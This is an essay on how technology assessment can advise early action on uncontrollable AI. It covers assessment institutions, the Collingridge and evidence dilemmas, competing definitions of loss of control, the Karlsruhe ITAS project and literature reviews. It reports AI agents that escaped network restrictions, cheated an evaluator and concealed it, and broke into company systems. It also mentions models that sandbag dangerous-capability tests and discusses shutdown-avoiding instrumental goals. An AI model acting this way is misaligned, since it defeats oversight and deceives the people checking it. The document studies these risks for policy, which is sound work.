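# Anticipatory technology assessment of uncontrollable AI: how recommendations for early action are made

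## What technology assessment is and why acting early is hard

Technology assessment (TA) is policy research on the short- and long-term consequences of a technology, done to inform decisions about it. These consequences can be physical, economic, legal, ethical or social. Someone assessing a new kind of battery would ask how it would affect the price of electricity, who mines the metals for it, how it burns, and what a parliament could do about these effects. TA is usually done for legislators, who have to vote on technologies they mostly do not know in detail.

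Anticipatory technology assessment starts before a technology's consequences appear, so assessors rely on scenarios, expert judgement and warning signs instead of accident statistics. Uncontrollable AI means AI systems over which humans have lost control or could not keep it. There is no record of a lasting loss of control over an advanced AI system, so anyone who recommends a test, a law or a pause to prevent one has to argue from scenarios, judgement and warning signs too. People disagree a good deal about whether such arguments should move policy. Some researchers want early action because they expect a late response to fail, while others think the scenarios are too speculative to guide laws. Much of this disagreement predates the current worry about AI, and practitioners of technology assessment have known its general form since about 1980.

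### The offices that do it

In the 1960s, the US Congress relied heavily on executive agencies for technical advice when voting on matters such as supersonic airliners and pollution, and some of those agencies were promoting the projects under consideration. Congress responded with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early notice of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the work. For each study, staff consulted outside experts and interested parties, often for more than a year, and wrote a report that laid out options for Congress and their probable results without recommending one. The office had finished some 750 studies when a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995. One criticism was that it was slow, which is a serious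 problem for anticipatory work because a two-year study of a fast-moving technology may describe something that no longer exists.

By then several European parliaments had their own arrangements for technology assessment, which differed in who did the work. In France and Finland, members of parliament do the assessments themselves. In Britain and Germany, a specialised office does them on parliament's behalf, and in the Netherlands and Switzerland, organisations with no direct link to parliament do them. The Danish Board of Technology became known for the consensus conference, at which a panel of lay citizens questions experts over several days and then writes the conclusions.

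The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, has since taken over technology assessment in Washington. It published a trial assessment of biometrics for border security in 2002 and has had a dedicated science and technology assessment team since 2019. GAO auditors routinely issue recommendations to agencies, but in technology assessments they mostly offer "policy options", as the OTA did. So the classic institutions have tended to lay out options without recommending one. An assessment that does recommend an option must also argue why it is the right one, given how much is still unknown.

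Another long-standing complaint concerns who controls the assessment. An assessor has to decide which costs to include, which indicators to use for harm, and what price to put on things that have no market. None of these decisions is neutral, and the technology's developers are often best placed to influence them. A 1980 book by Ian Barbour on technology and human values contains the harshest version of the complaint, that TA amounts to a defence of technology by people with a stake in it. The OTA does not fit this description well, since its studies of missile defence in the 1980s angered the programme's supporters. The complaint is stronger for AI, because the developers hold most of the test data.

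### Forms of assessment that start earlier

Constructive TA, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s, is aimed mainly at the people who design a technology rather than at regulators. While the design is still open, the assessor brings developers together with prospective users and others whom the product will affect, and they work through how it might turn out in use. If this succeeds, the developers change the product, and parliament may never be involved. The method depends on developers who are willing to listen and who have the time and money to change course.

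David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment in 2002. It takes place within a research programme, usually well before there is a product. Social scientists work alongside the laboratory scientists for the life of the programme. They study how comparable technologies fared, map where the research is heading, track what the public thinks of it, and report back while the scientists can still change direction.

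Vision assessment examines the futures people invoke when they debate a technology. In the early 2000s, some advocates of nanotechnology promised almost free manufacturing, and some critics feared self-replicating machines that would consume the biosphere. Neither technology existed, but both visions shaped the public debate. An assessor asks who is promoting a vision, what it assumes about facts and values, how plausible the factual assumptions are, and which decision it is meant to bring about. The method suits AI fairly well because people predict both general abundance and human extinction, and it applies equally to promises and warnings.

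Anticipatory governance, in Guston's account, joins foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight here means working out several plausible futures without trying to pick the true one. Engagement means drawing lay people into the discussion before opinions have set, and integration means bringing social scientists and ethicists into the laboratory so that what they notice can alter the research. Guston and his colleagues developed the approach on nanotechnology at Arizona State University, and he was at pains to keep anticipation apart from prediction. The aim is a capacity to respond, somewhat as physical training prepares a person for efforts that nobody has scheduled. (The phrase also has a looser use, for any government that steers by forecasts and data.)

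### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these approaches move the work earlier, and all of them face a difficulty that David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The first part is an information problem, because nobody can easily predict a technology's effects until its makers have developed it extensively and many people use it. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second part is a power problem, because by the time the need for change is plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is hard, slow and expensive.

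One of his illustrations was the motor car. Members of a British royal commission on motor cars in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Their view was reasonable, because the dust was already visible and road engineers could deal with it. Smog, mass road deaths and cities that people cannot cross on foot had not yet appeared, and no one could have justified restrictions based on a guess about them. By the time those effects became obvious, whole industries, suburbs and working lives had grown up around the car.

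The example shows that early assessors usually do find a problem, but it is the one that happens to be visible, and they may use up their influence on it. The bare statement of the dilemma leaves this out. An early assessment of AI could go wrong in the same way, by concentrating on whichever problem is easiest to see, as the assessors in the example did with dust.

The dilemma is also a matter of degree. Governments did get seat belts and catalytic converters into cars, though decades late and at some expense. Over time, people learn more about a technology's effects, but changing course becomes harder. There may be a period in between when they know enough to act and still can. Its length depends on how fast the technology spreads, how soon its effects show, and whether anyone can withdraw it. Collingridge mainly proposed ways to keep technologies easy to correct.

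Loss of control does not fit this scheme neatly. The car's harms were distinct from its entrenchment, but when humans can no longer correct an AI system, that inability is itself the harm, or at least the start of it. Waiting for a confirmed and permanent case before acting therefore means waiting until the power problem is complete. This holds only for the severe version of loss of control. If control can also slip in small ways that people notice and repair, and these count as cases, then evidence accumulates gradually and the dilemma is much milder.

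### The evidence dilemma

AI policymakers face the same problem under a newer name, the "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make consequential decisions about AI, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to make them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, used the term in a preliminary report published in July 2026. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the point. Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

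Other UN texts describe the dilemma in different ways. According to the page that presents the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, clear evidence may come too late for anyone to act on it. UN News (2026) explained instead that once enough data exist, the technology may already have moved on. Faster measurement would solve this second problem by keeping the evidence current, but it would do much less for a government that has up-to-date evidence and no remaining means of acting on it.

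Collingridge argued that evidence about technology in general comes late because the effects have not happened yet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds other causes for AI. Some of the missing evidence exists inside companies, because developers know a great deal about their own systems and, apart from some disclosures that the law requires, choose what to share. Developers also largely design the safety tests, and the tests become less informative over time. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score close to perfect on a growing number of the rest. A test that nearly every model passes can no longer be used to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. The panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

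One problem on the panel's list is that an AI model may distort its own test results. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and one that can also deceive could deliberately do worse on a test for dangerous abilities. AI agents, which plan and carry out actions with tools and with little human direction at each step, are also hard to test because their behaviour depends on their surroundings and on the other agents they meet. An early test that finds no danger is therefore less reassuring for AI than for a car or a drug.

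The panel offers less material on the power side, but it is fairly concrete. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took about 15 years after the arrival of the World Wide Web to reach a billion. The comparison uses different thresholds, but the difference in speed is real. The panel's point about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is stronger. A developer cannot recall these parameters once they are released, so such a model can go from easy to change to hard to change in an afternoon.

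Collingridge's assumption that a technology is easy to change early on is doubtful for most governments in the case of AI. By the panel's figures, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and those firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. Most states depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully audit, so they face both the information problem and the power problem from the start.

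The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists responses. Evaluators can replace fixed question sets with live tasks in changing environments. Researchers can develop interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to search for hidden dangerous behaviour. Developers and authorities can keep measuring after release and collect incident reports. These steps would help by producing evidence earlier, but none of them by itself gives a government more power to act on it. The panel also concedes that there is little evidence on whether governance measures work. It counts more than 40 types of instrument and finds that people rarely measure their effects, so a lawmaker who acts early has little evidence about the remedy as well as the risk.

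The evidence dilemma does not show that a given risk is real, since one could invoke it for any feared effect of any technology, including the many that never occurred. It explains why waiting can produce misses, which are failures to act against real risks. It does not establish how many false alarms, or actions against risks that were not real, one should accept to avoid those misses. Most of the disagreement about AI policy is over that question.

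### What counts as loss of control

"Loss of control" means different things in different fields. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a definition in other safety-critical fields but found none they could borrow. In aviation the phrase can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, in the car industry to a vehicle leaving the path the driver intended, and in cybersecurity to someone gaining unauthorised access to personal data.

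*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for a September brief, counts control over an autonomous AI system as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The July report had used the term without formally defining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, uses a similar definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code classes this as a systemic risk, a term that ordinarily means a risk of large-scale harm to a society or economy but has a narrower legal meaning in the Act. Stix and colleagues point out that the Code does not imply that the loss must be irreversible.

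The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition. In the 2025 edition, which Stix and colleagues examined, loss of control requires that there be no clear path to regaining it, and the 2026 edition keeps that condition. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 has a much broader definition, which a system meets if it behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

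*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, outlines an incident from the summer of 2026 that shows the effect of the choice. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, but people eventually stopped the activity.

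| Definition | What it turns on | Was the 2026 incident a case? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Yes, if failing to constrain it is enough; doubtful, if humans must also be unable to stop it |
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; may be reversible | Arguably yes, and in any event it bears on a risk that developers must assess |
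| *International AI Safety Report* | No clear path to regaining control | No, since people regained it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of several departures from instructions, rules or scope | Yes, on several counts |

The panel's row is uncertain because the "or" in "cannot direct, constrain or stop" is ambiguous. The phrase may mean that humans can do none of the three, or that they have failed at any one of them. OpenAI's staff clearly did not constrain the agents for a while, but could stop them once they knew. The word "reliably" is a reason to count the incident, because control that returns only after somebody notices a break-in at another company is hardly reliable. Still, two careful readers could apply the same sentence and record different numbers of cases.

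The choice of definition affects whether people act early. Under the Safety Report's definition, no cases have occurred so far, so someone who demands cases before acting could wait until it is too late. Under the senators' definition, cases are common but mostly trivial, and a legislature that hears about each one will soon stop paying attention. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions encourage false alarms about events that fall short of loss of control, and also make early warning signs hard to recognise.

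Stix and colleagues grade cases on two scales: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. After placing 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales, they distinguish three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Its upper limit is the level of economic damage at which US authorities begin to treat an event as a national one. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. It is therefore an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Stix and colleagues say that none of these boundaries is exact. The 2026 incident was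 probably a deviation under this scheme, unless the damage turns out to be much larger than it looks.

Grading helps with the dilemma because people can study deviations before anything worse happens. These deviations may not tell us much about the strict kind, though. If a system slips its restrictions and is then caught, that shows restrictions can fail, but not that a more capable system would escape for good. The House of Lords Library reports that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, but that nobody knows how fast this will continue or whether systems would use them. It adds that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. The panel's wording is probably the best starting point for an assessor because it includes events that people can still learn from, as long as the assessor also records how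 bad each one was and how hard it was to end.

The assessor therefore starts by settling the question and the definition and testing the assumptions behind them. The assessor then traces the routes by which humans could lose control, collects and combines expert judgement on those routes, and chooses early warning signs, which are observable events or measurements that would show loss of control by a particular route coming closer. It makes sense to decide whether to act on incomplete evidence, and to write recommendations for developers and lawmakers, only after these steps.

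## Setting the question and testing its assumptions

Most assessments begin when someone agrees to fund them, and the wording of the question already excludes some possible answers. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany ran a project on uncontrollable AI in 2024 and 2025. The project is a good example because ITAS published the plan, the calls for outside expertise and the first results.

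### The Karlsruhe project

The German research ministry funded a two-part project on the systemic and existential risks of AI. Reinhard Heil led the part on existential risks. According to that part's web page, ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, his team wanted to know whether AI could escape control in the future and so pose an existential risk. They planned a literature review to provide material for a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. They would then interview experts to test the results of both and relate them to Germany.

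The order is sensible, but gaps in each step carry over to the next. If the reviewers overlook an argument, the survey questions will probably omit it too, and the experts may never get to judge it.

As of July 2026, only the review had led to published findings. ITAS listed it among the project's publications, along with an interview and several talks, but listed neither Delphi results nor the outside expert report on technical conditions, for which it had invited bids. Neither seems to have appeared elsewhere. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the experts agreed with the reviewers, or whether the survey took place.

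The invitation itself is public, and it is the most instructive document of the project. In ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, the institute offered up to 70,000 euros for about five months' work, from May to September 2025. It told bidders to leave the scenarios themselves aside and examine the conditions that would have to hold for such scenarios to occur, and how far they already did. The bidders had to cover five matters:

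- which capabilities the literature gives as reasons for concern, and which of these current systems have;
- how anyone could demonstrate these capabilities, and whether it makes sense to test them singly when the danger may lie in a combination;
- which outside conditions, such as access to resources or connections to other systems, would turn the capabilities into a loss of control;
- whether there is evidence for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, and how far current systems can already develop such goals;
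- which technical countermeasures exist, and whether they are feasible.

Asking about conditions gives the assessor something to check now. A laboratory can test whether a present system can plan over several days or copy itself to another computer, whereas nobody can test a prediction that an AI system will overpower humanity in 2040. The approach also suits the habits of the field. In a 2024 interview with the novelist and AI commentator Karl von Wendt, Heil remarked that technology assessors avoid concrete statements about the more distant future. Von Wendt, who favours a moratorium on general-purpose AI, asked in the same interview for more research on the necessary and sufficient conditions for uncontrollability, so that people could draw red lines. He takes the scenarios very seriously, yet he wanted much the same study as an institute that calls them speculative.

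The weakness of the approach is that the list of conditions comes from scenarios people have already thought of, so it leaves out any route to loss of control that nobody has described. The assessor can reduce this problem by asking experts for missing conditions, but can't remove it.

### Sorting a claim into its parts

ITAS also told bidders to distinguish between verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture, but did not define them. A workable reading is that verified knowledge is what someone has observed or proved, a well-founded assumption has good reasons behind it but may turn out to be false, and a conjecture is possible, but nobody has the evidence to say how likely it is.

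The interview with von Wendt contains a good claim to practise on. He told Heil that once an AI system pursues any goal and can make plans that include itself, a conflict with humans follows almost inevitably. The system can't reach its goal if humans switch it off, so avoiding shutdown becomes an intermediate goal, and so does gaining power. This is a version of the instrumental convergence that the tender asked about. A newspaper might shorten the claim to "Advanced AI will resist being switched off, whatever its goal, and humanity will lose control", which combines at least four separate claims.

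The first assumption is that a system can't work towards its goal while it is off. This is true nearly by definition and counts as verified, although a system that has already handed the job to others may lose little by being off.

The second claim is that some AI agents bypass restrictions while they work on a task. This is also verified, since OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026. The incident shows only that the agents evaded constraints, not that they were trying to avoid shutdown. An assessor in 2024 would have had to put this claim in a lower class, because von Wendt himself said that year that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense.

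The third assumption is that avoiding shutdown will often be useful to systems that plan far ahead, and that some will try to do it. This looks well founded. Von Wendt points to principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with getting a contractor to do what the client wants, where the problem is familiar. But whether a system resists shutdown depends a good deal on how far ahead it plans, what it would risk by resisting, and whether its training has made accepting shutdown one of its aims.

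The fourth is that nearly all advanced systems will do this forcefully enough to take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined the leading defences of instrumental convergence and argued that none establishes it in the strong form this conclusion needs. If he is right, the claim remains a conjecture that may still be true.

Sorting the claims shows which ones each recommendation depends on. A lawmaker who wants developers to test whether their agents accept shutdown needs only the third claim, and arguably only the second. Someone who wants to halt development because extinction is likely needs something close to the fourth. Each label also needs a date, because the second claim changed class within two years and a report delivered in September 2025 would have missed the change.

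ITAS made this task harder than necessary by describing instrumental convergence in the tender as the assumption that *all* intelligent agents develop such intermediate goals. A single counterexample refutes that version. A bidder could therefore have truthfully reported that the thesis fails, even though the weaker claim, that many agents would develop such goals, had not been refuted and was still worrying.

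### Existential or systemic risk

The assessor next has to decide which kind of harm to study. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, ITAS's tender for the other half of the project, set quite different questions. ITAS conceded that systemic risk has no generally recognised definition, and treated it as a threat to a system's functions that comes from complex interactions between its parts. It wanted bidders to learn from cases such as the role of high-frequency trading in a flash crash, a sudden market fall that automated trading accelerates. It also pointed out that a company can switch off several malfunctioning chatbots without much harm, while similar malfunctions among agents in an energy network could cause a blackout.

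An assessor asking an existential question looks mainly for a system capable enough to defeat every attempt to correct it, and finds very little direct evidence. If the question is systemic, the assessor looks at many fairly ordinary systems and the links between them. Evidence is then much easier to find, because crashes and outages happen and people investigate them. But this evidence may be irrelevant to the existential question. A parliament could read an excellent study of cascading failures in a power grid and learn nothing about a single agent that evades its operators.

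Research on systemic risks is also at an early stage. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) has the same title as the tender and may have resulted from it, though this is unconfirmed. It provides a taxonomy of risks and a notation for drawing how AI systems interact. By its own description, it is a first step and does not cover all relevant domains.

European law complicates the choice, because the EU AI Act deals with loss of control under the heading of systemic risk. Orwat, Staab and Gazos, in *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*, a conference paper from the same Karlsruhe institute, object that the Act treats such risks as caused by an individual provider or user, which poorly fits feedback between systems and failures that cascade from one company to the next. They think the study of systemic risk could provide a link to existential risk, at least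 for safety, security and the environment. They consider the link an open question for fundamental rights and democracy, and do not want these to get less attention because of that. An assessor writing for European lawmakers should state which meaning of "systemic" applies, since readers will otherwise assume the legal one.

### Sudden or gradual catastrophe

If the assessor chooses existential risk, they must also choose how fast to assume the catastrophe would come. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events lead to extinction or an irreversible decline. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, a long series of less severe disruptions weakens society's resilience until a further shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

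The usual example of the decisive kind is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that humans might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use, so it kills them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2035, in which problems that might have been manageable alone compound one another. It is called "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Convincing fakes have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals exploit badly secured household devices, governments watch everyone, and opaque financial products have weakened the markets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down the markets, people no longer trust the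 authorities who try to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh compares the two pathways on three properties of complex systems. In the decisive pathway, one AI system's effects cascade through all of civilisation, the system has access to all critical infrastructure, and feedback runs in one direction, always strengthening its control. In the accumulative pathway, local harms compound over time, only some infrastructure is connected to important AI systems, and feedback runs in many directions between AI, markets and politics.

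One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the present world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 from one region to every economy. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. Another objection is that nobody can track the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that attention to complexity is an advantage of the model, which doesn't really settle whether the tracking is feasible. Kasirzadeh ends by calling for computer simulations to substantiate the accumulative hypothesis, and says there is no inherent reason to think it less likely than the decisive one.

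The recommendations depend on which kind of risk the assessor assumes. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh suggests strict central control, perhaps through a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation, along with plans for a rapid response. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of local and regional bodies that monitor AI's effects, roughly as environmental agencies do. An assessor who assumes one kind of risk without saying so has therefore decided much of the advice before collecting any evidence.

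Much of the perfect storm also happens without any AI system escaping human control. It fits poorly into the two halves of the Karlsruhe division, because its causes are gradual and systemic but its outcome is existential. A study of uncontrollable AI may reasonably leave most of it out, provided the report states the omission and doesn't present its result as an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

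### Reviewing what others assume

Once the scope is settled, the assessor can examine the assumptions in the existing literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did this for the Karlsruhe project. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and for phrases such as "uncontrollable AI". They removed 45 duplicates from the 233 records they found, and kept 110 of the remaining 188 after reading the abstracts. At least two of the three authors then read each remaining article and filled in a coding sheet. They discarded another 29 articles that did not meet their criteria, which left 81.

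They asked of each paper how it defines AI and links it to existential risk, how it handles time and probability, and which social and material conditions it considers. They found that many papers measure AI against humans, often by its success in games and tests. A considerable share define the dangerous kind of AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that machines will acquire these traits instead of showing how. The papers often shift from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI on a par with humans, which they define badly.

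On the second question, Bareis and colleagues found numbers nearly everywhere. One author in the corpus argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Two others suggest that a certain type of AI agent could lower the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. The reviewers think such figures suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge can support. This false precision can reassure as well as alarm, as the 0.05% figure shows. The reviewers object equally to talk of a sudden breakthrough, which implies a short window for action.

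The third finding by Bareis and colleagues is that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. These papers present AI as an autonomous agent that just keeps getting better. Bareis and colleagues name a few exceptions, including an earlier article by Thorstad on physical and economic limits to growth in AI capabilities. They conclude that the futures in this literature are closer to "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise.

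They used these findings to write a checklist of questions for anyone who has to judge a scenario. The table below applies a shortened version to the two scenarios from the previous part.

| What to examine | Questions | Paperclip maximiser | Perfect storm of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Do games and tests stand in for general ability? Does the author equate human and machine capacities? Which metaphors appear? | Treats the system as a single-minded rival of humanity | Hardly compares the two |
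| Speculative assumptions | Does the definition rest on consciousness or the like? Does the subject change from AI to AGI, and on what grounds? What would prove that control has gone? | Starts from superintelligence without explaining how it arises | Mostly extends present systems; gives no clear test for the tipping point |
| Signs of development | Is growth linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances? Does the author treat the risk as calculable? Does the tone suggest a rupture? | Sudden rupture, no figures | Slow build-up, no figures, dramatic end |
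| Social and material setting | Do economics, materials and politics enter the argument? Who owns and regulates the systems? | Practically absent | Central, though regulators achieve very little |
| Who is speaking | Does the author or employer gain from attention to the subject? | An academic philosopher | A university researcher |

The paperclip maximiser does badly on the checklist, but the test is a little unfair because Bostrom used the example to show that a harmless-looking goal could have terrible results, not to make a forecast. The perfect storm does better because it includes much more real-world detail. That detail makes the scenario easier to believe, but each additional event that has to happen makes the whole sequence less likely. The checklist has no score, and a scenario can do well on every question and still be wrong. It is good at exposing missing steps in an argument,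 though, and an assessor should use it on reassuring scenarios as well.

### The "if and then" objection

Bareis and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's 2007 criticism of the ethics of nanotechnology. *Against nanoethics*, a commentary on his argument, explains it with an example. An author writes that if it is possible to build things molecule by molecule, then we must prepare for global abundance and adjust our economies. By the end the "if" is forgotten, and adjusting the economy looks like an urgent task. The call for early ethical debate has made the technology seem more likely, although nobody has tested whether it can work. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". He also thought that ethical concern is limited, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while present developments need it.

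An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way, for example by reasoning that a superintelligent system with the wrong goal could end humanity, so governments must act today. Nordmann's remedy is to examine the present conditions that determine whether the assumed development can happen, which the Karlsruhe tender also required.

But a conditional claim can justify precautions even when everyone remembers the "if". People insure their houses against fires they do not expect. When the possible loss is very large, even a small probability may justify some expense, though how much is a separate decision. Nordmann's objection therefore applies to authors who drop the condition, but not to those who keep it and attach a probability. Bareis and colleagues would criticise many in the second group for false precision. Together, the two criticisms leave almost no acceptable way to write about an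 uncertain catastrophe, which seems too strict. An assessor can still state the condition, give the evidence on whether it holds, and offer a rough probability range with reasons.

### How far the critique reaches

The review by Bareis and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. They searched only the two databases because they expected stricter standards of argument there, but they also cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate this debate. Much technical research on AI appears first, or only, as preprints and company reports. Kasirzadeh, for instance, cites two preprints: Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of power-seeking AI and a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on testing models for extreme risks. The review's search was not designed to find such work. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover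 every view in the field, and they suspect that critics publish elsewhere. The filter therefore probably removed strong arguments on both sides.

It also let in some papers that few AI safety researchers would accept as representative. One applies the theologian Romano Guardini's thought to "evil machines", and another proposes creating humanoid robots as heirs to the human species. Such papers belong in a study of how academics write about the subject, but they are of little use in judging the best case for concern. Because the reviewers mostly report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", readers can't easily tell how much these papers affect the overall results.

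The date of the search also matters, because it took place almost two years before the incident with OpenAI's agents. In 2024, it was fair to complain that authors assumed autonomous behaviour without giving evidence of it. An assessor who repeats the complaint today has to take account of that incident, even though it was far from an extinction scenario.

Bad arguments for a conclusion also do not make it false. If all 81 papers argued poorly, they would give no good reason to expect a catastrophe, which is useful to know before quoting them to a parliament, but the size of the risk would remain an open question. The strongest finding is that the papers neglect material conditions, and taking these into account could make the risk look larger or smaller. Shortages of chips or power would slow development, while heavy investment and competition between states would speed it up and leave less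 time for safety work.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also object that the whole subject takes attention from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends the discussion of existential risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In his interview, Heil mentions the German columnist Sascha Lobo, who warned that AI companies benefit when people worry about speculative future risks and forget the present ones. Bareis and colleagues add that public and political attention is limited, so attention to one future leaves less for other things.

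Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short lead texts on one topic: catastrophic risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

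The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms, although it should have fallen if the distraction objection held for public opinion. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. In all groups of the third study, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms more likely, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

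In the second study, however, people who had read headlines about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. (The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.) The third study, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a good reason to doubt the second study's result, but not enough to dismiss it.

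The article's title is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines in a survey are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the participants came from a commercial panel that the researchers balanced only for ideology and gender.

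Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked at public opinion from a campaigner's perspective. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits fairly well with the Zurich results, since a message that moves few people is unlikely to draw much attention away from other concerns. It also gives assessors a practical reason to be cautious about putting extinction on the first page of a report.

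Neither study covers the version of the objection that matters most for policy, which concerns legislators' time, research money and regulators' staff. These are limited in a way that worry is not, and a survey of the public can't show how institutions divide them. Researchers could study this by counting the grants, hearings and staff positions devoted to each kind of risk before and after 2023, when two widely publicised open letters warned of the dangers of advanced AI. The two tenders in Karlsruhe, at least, had the same ceiling of 70,000 euros.

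## Working out how control could be lost

An assessor can use a scenario in which humans lose control of an AI system only once someone has written down the steps that lead there. The assessor can then check which steps current systems could already take, and a developer can try to block one of them. The steps are hard to work out because there is no past case of lasting loss of control to study. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had techniques for a milder form of this problem, because the accidents they most want to prevent are very rare.

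In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for techniques that AI developers could borrow. They started from an international standard on risk assessment, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten out of more than 100. Six help to find and trace routes to harm, and the other four, including the Delphi survey of experts, are mainly for estimating or ranking risks. They concede that the ten will not be enough and that developers must also test their models for dangerous abilities. They suggest ways to use the techniques for AI but did not try them out.

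They left out techniques for making people do routine work reliably, because in 2023 AI companies seemed to have no routine tasks that could cause a catastrophe if someone did them badly. They added that this might change once employees had to oversee dangerous systems. Staff now supervise AI agents as part of their ordinary work, so an assessor should probably include these techniques.

### Six techniques

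Scenario analysis works forwards from the present. A group picks a few driving forces, which are trends or events likely to shape the outcome, and writes a short story for each consistent combination of ways those forces could develop. Two forces that can each go two ways give four scenarios. For AI agents, the forces might be how often companies let agents act without approval and how well monitoring keeps up. The group then asks what could go wrong in each scenario, including the most favorable one.

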